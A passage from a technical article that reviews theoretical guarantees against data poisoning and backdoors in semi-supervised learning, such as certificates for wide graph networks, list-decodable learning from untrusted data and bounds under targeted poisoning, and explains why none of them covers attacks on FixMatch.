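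The proof relies on the fact that, as a network's layers become very wide, training it gives the same result as training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose solution satisfies a known set of equations. The researchers combine those equations with limits on what the attacker can change, and a solver then looks for the worst case. If the predicted class stays the same even then, the prediction is certified. The hardest part of the calculation grows with the number of labeled items, so the method suits semi-supervised learning, where few items are labeled.

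In one experiment, the network had 20 labeled and 1,215 unlabeled articles, and the attacker could alter 10% of the unlabeled ones. The baseline was a network that ignores the links and therefore never trains on the unlabeled articles, so poison in them can't affect its training. For small to moderate changes, nearly all the graph networks had a higher certified accuracy than this baseline. In this setting, an owner can train on untrusted unlabeled data and still prove a higher accuracy under attack than with the labeled data alone.

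This doesn't carry over to FixMatch. These graph networks learn only from the given labels, so they have no pseudo-labels and no feedback loop to analyse. Unlabeled articles affect them because the network mixes each article's content with that of linked articles. The certificate also assumes that no new items are added, so it wouldn't cover someone who uploads a series of blended images. For networks of ordinary width, it holds only approximately and with high probability.

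### A small verified set and a large untrusted one

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proposes a model that sounds close to semi-supervised learning. The learner has a few verified examples and a large collection in which only a fraction α is genuine. The rest, which may be the majority, can be anything.

Suppose half of a collection of numbers cluster around 0 and the other half around 10, and we want the average of the genuine half. We can't tell from the collection alone which half is genuine, but we can narrow the answer to two candidates, and one verified number near 0 is then enough to choose between them. More generally, poison that resembles genuine data can shift an estimate only a little, while poison that would shift it a lot stands out and can be removed. The algorithm uses this to reduce the possible models to a small set, and the verified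 examples help to choose among them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how to make the candidates more accurate, which would also improve the final choice.

The guarantee concerns the average loss on genuine data. The small set contains a model whose loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{S\,r}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

where S measures how much the genuine examples differ in their effect on the model, and r is the size of the range of models considered. With 0.1% poison, α is 0.999 and the factor 1/√α is 1.0005. With no poison it is 1, so the bound hardly improves as the poison disappears. It was designed for collections with far more bad data than Carlini's attack needs. For linear classification, Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous", because a model that ignores its input may already satisfy it.

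Two other assumptions fail for FixMatch. The theory requires convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. It also requires a fixed loss for every untrusted example. An unlabeled image has no loss until the model predicts its label, and that prediction changes during training.

### Average accuracy and chosen errors

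A model with a backdoor can also give the same answers to ordinary photographs as a model without one. No number of verified photographs can then tell the two apart unless some contain the trigger. For the same reason, "safe" semi-supervised learning doesn't rule out poisoning. It aims to ensure that adding unlabeled data won't make a model less accurate on average than training on the labeled data alone. A model can meet that standard and still misclassify the one photograph the attacker cares about, which makes up 0.01% of a test set of 10,000.

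The theorem in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* has the same gap. It bounds the defended model's average loss if the pseudo-labels are nearly right on average. Each wrong pseudo-label counts twice in the theorem's measure of error, once for the class it adds and once for the class it omits. If all 50 of Carlini's poisoned images had wrong pseudo-labels, they would add 100/50,000, or 0.002, to that measure. The roughly 1,700 wrong pseudo-labels in an ordinary FixMatch run add about 0.07. A clean-label backdoor adds nothing because its pseudo-labels are correct.

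Levine and Feizi call such guarantees distributional. Their own guarantees are pointwise, meaning that they apply to a particular input. Theory for labeled data shows that the difference can be large. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) studies an attacker who may choose different poison for each test input. If the attacker can corrupt one example in a thousand without targeting a particular input, some learner can keep its error to around one in a thousand. If the attacker can target each input, an ordinary learner that works well on clean data can fail on nearly all of them.

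Learners designed to resist targeted attacks do better. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) proves that, when some rule of the chosen type fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is on the order of the poison rate times the VC dimension. Ignoring constants, 0.1% poison gives 1% error for a dimension of 10 and no guarantee for a dimension of 1,000. If no rule fits perfectly, the extra error is roughly the square root of that product, according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). With 0.1% poison and a dimension of 10, the extra error is about 10 percentage points.

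These lower limits apply to attackers who corrupt labeled examples. They don't apply directly when only the unlabeled data is poisoned, because the victim can always train on the clean labeled examples alone. For pseudo-label methods such as FixMatch, none of these theorems establishes how much of the accuracy gained from unlabeled data the victim would have to give up to rule out an error chosen by the attacker.
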